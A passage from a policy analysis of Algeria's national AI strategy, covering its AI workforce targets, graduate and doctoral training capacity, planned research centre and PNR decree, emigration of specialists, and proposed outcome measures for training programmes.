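If every computing graduate counts towards the target, Algeria can come close to it, and might exceed it, without training more people. If half the students left after a three-year degree instead of staying for five, the same 57,000 students would produce about 14,000 graduates a year. Dropouts would lower that number.

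If only people with an AI master's degree or an engineering diploma from ENSIA count, the target is out of reach. Each of the 74 master's programmes would have to produce about 157 graduates a year to supply 11,600. With two-year courses and 20 students per teacher, the programmes would need around 1,160 teachers. The new doctoral school could supply them in about 11 years if all its graduates went into teaching, and the first won't finish before 2030.

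Short courses are the only way to train 50,000 additional people in time. A national vocational training system could find the hundred classrooms needed all year, but 100 good instructors would be harder to find.

The government's other targets leave the definition unclear. In August, ITWeb reported a target of 30,000 AI engineers by 2030. That month, the digital transformation expert Djallal Bouabdallah gave the same number in L'Expression's *L’écosystème algérien de l’IA est en pleine émergence*, but for AI specialists. By September the figure was 50,000 specialists. The ministry may have raised its target by two thirds, or the 30,000 engineers may be part of the 50,000. Even 30,000 engineers would require four classes of 7,500, each about 71 times the size of ENSIA's first class.

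The 500,000 specialists in information and communications technology are a wider group, which could include network technicians and web developers. Njoya linked the 12-week programme to that target, so a person who finishes it might count towards the 500,000, the 50,000 or both.

The ministry could set separate targets for researchers who develop new methods, engineers who build and maintain systems, and practitioners who adapt existing tools. This would be more useful than one large number because it would be obvious if Algeria had plenty of practitioners but almost nobody to teach the next group.

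### A research centre, a decree and a call for projects

Three research projects are under way, or at least in preparation, outside the committees: a national research centre for AI and data, a national research programme (PNR) on AI, and a call for projects from a network of AI researchers.

No report gives the centre's location, director or staff size. A public research centre in Algeria normally needs an executive decree, so the decree is worth watching for.

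The main choice is whether the centre hires its own researchers or shares them with universities. A centre with its own staff can work on one problem for years without interruptions from teaching. But Algeria has few experienced AI researchers, and each one who moves to the centre full time leaves one fewer for the 306 doctoral students. Joint posts, with perhaps three days a week at the centre and two at a school, would limit this loss. They would also let the centre start in borrowed offices instead of waiting for a building.

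The PNR, the state's research programme, can't start until the prime minister signs its decree, which was only an outline on 20 October. At its meeting that day, the network also planned a call for researchers to join projects, which Nasreddine said would open at the beginning of November.

Coverage of the strategy up to early December includes neither a signed decree nor the text of a call. The call may still have gone out, because a network can email laboratories without telling the press, but a decree would appear in the *Journal officiel*.

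The order of these two steps matters to researchers. If the call depends on PNR money, teams could spend November and December writing proposals and then wait for a signature. If the network has its own budget, it can start small projects at once. A good call would specify the funding source, the amount for each project, the deadline, the selection criteria and who will own the results.

The call could also solve the doctoral school's problem of finding topics. Each funded project could include one or two doctoral students and a public body that has promised its data. The student working on leaking pipes, for example, would then start with a supervisor, a water company and funding, rather than spend the first year looking for them. The ministry has good reason to link the call to the school soon, because 102 students are due to start at about the same time.

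### Keeping the people Algeria trains

Official plans treat the emigration of skilled people as a serious problem but don't measure it. Njoya reported that the digital strategy aims to reduce the "brain drain" significantly, and Bouabdallah warned against training talented people without creating enough opportunities to keep them in Algeria, but neither gave a figure for its current size. Algerians abroad sit on the state's advisory bodies, which shows that some specialists left and still want to help, but not how many left or how many of this year's graduates will.

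ENSIA could telephone all 105 of its graduates in a week. Some will be in doctoral programmes after the July competitions, and the school could ask the rest where they work and whether they use AI there. Calling the whole class would avoid sampling error, though some graduates may not answer.

Emigration changes the arithmetic of the target. The number that matters to Algerian employers is roughly

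specialists at work = people trained × share who stay × share whose job involves AI

If Algeria trained 50,000 people, 75% stayed and 60% of those found work in AI, it would have 22,500 specialists at work. Raising the share who stay to 85% would add 3,000 more. To match that through training alone, Algeria would need about 6,700 more trainees. These percentages are invented for the example, but the comparison shows why keeping people can be cheaper than replacing them.

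Some specialists who leave Algeria return with experience they couldn't have gained at home, and others supervise students or send work to Algerian companies from abroad. Those who stay aren't all available to Algerian employers, because they can work online for foreign companies. An engineer in Oran who works for a company in Paris helps the economy by spending her salary in Algeria, but she isn't available to work for the tax directorate.

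Echorouk reported that the October meeting with companies included a proposal to recruit specialists on special terms. Pay is the obvious term to change, but no salary scale has been reported, so it is impossible to say whether the offers would compete with foreign ones. They may not need to match salaries in Paris, because living costs are lower in Algeria and many people would rather stay near their families.

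A supplement of $20,000 a year for 100 researchers would cost only $2 million, about a seventh of the annual cost of the example cluster of 1,000 GPUs. Fairness is the harder problem. If a new recruit earns three times as much as a professor already there, the professor may start looking abroad too. The ministry could reduce this risk by letting existing staff compete for the supplement, with published criteria and a fixed term.

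Good pay won't keep a researcher who waits two months for a GPU or a year for permission to use a dataset. Special employment terms could include a small research budget, guaranteed computing time and fewer teaching hours in the first two years. Returning researchers may also need help finding a job for their partner or a school place for their child.

### People first, or jobs and equipment?

The argument for starting with people is that training them takes longest, and GPUs sit idle until someone can use them. Students can learn a lot on small models and a few shared GPUs. Trained people also create some of their own jobs, by founding companies or by showing a ministry what it could do with its data. The tax-law project supports this argument, since its equipment was ready in October and its scarcest resource is specialists' time.

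The argument for starting with jobs and equipment is that an engineer who finds no interesting work within six months will take an offer abroad or a job unrelated to AI. Bouabdallah said he knew of too little public evidence to conclude that any Algerian sector had adopted AI on a large scale. If he is right, it is hard to see where 50,000 specialists would work. Employers also help decide what is worth teaching, and without them universities tend to teach what their staff already know.

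Employers' needs are changing quickly. Algeria's science academy held a workshop on AI and the labour market on 26 October, which Arhab and Benmouloud both attended. The academy's president, Mohamed Hichem Kara, said there that AI had moved beyond research and become an economic force, according to allAfrica's *L'AAST organise un atelier sur l'intelligence artificielle et le marché du travail* (2026). AI systems now do much of the routine programming that junior engineers used to do. A student who starts a five-year degree in 2026 will finish in 2031. By then, knowing a field such as tax or water and being able to check an AI system's work may be more valuable than being able to write code.

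The best order for starting the programmes probably depends on how long each one takes. Doctorates need to start now, because the first students can't finish before 2030 and the country will need them as teachers whatever happens to the job market. Twelve-week courses can wait until employers are ready to hire. If a hospital decides to hire ten people to work with its data, a vocational institute can train them in three months, and the hospital can help choose the projects. Training thousands of practitioners before employers ask for them is the riskiest option, even though it would contribute most to the 50,000 target.

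### What to count instead of enrolment

Enrolment is easy to announce in September, but it is a poor measure of what students can do later. The table lists better measures and the earliest date each could be available.

| Programme | Easy figure | Better measure | Available from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENSIA degree | Graduates | Share working in AI in Algeria a year later | June 2027 |
| 12-week course | Places | Share in work that uses the training six months later | January 2027 |
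| Doctoral school | Candidates and places | Share who defend a thesis within four years | About 2031 |
| PNR projects | Projects funded | Projects in use at a public body or company two years after they end | After 2030, for three-year projects that start in 2027 |

The doctoral school needs to know before 2031 whether it is working. After one year, it could publish how many students have left, and how many of the others meet regularly with a supervisor and have the data they need. If 30 of the 102 students are still waiting for data, the ministry can act.

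The water company project worked if repair crews find more leaks per day with the model than without it. This is a better test than counting publications, because researchers can produce many papers that nobody uses. If the company stops using the model when the student leaves, the project needed an engineer to take over.

Even employment figures can overstate a course's effect. If 70% of participants have an AI job six months later, they may have been strong candidates who would have found one anyway. When a course has more applicants than places, the ministry can compare the last people it admitted with the first people it turned down, who are usually very similar. If 60% of the rejected group also have AI jobs, the course raised the chance by about ten percentage points. The ministry would need to keep the rejected applicants' contact details and get their permission to call, which is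 much easier to do on the application form than two years later.
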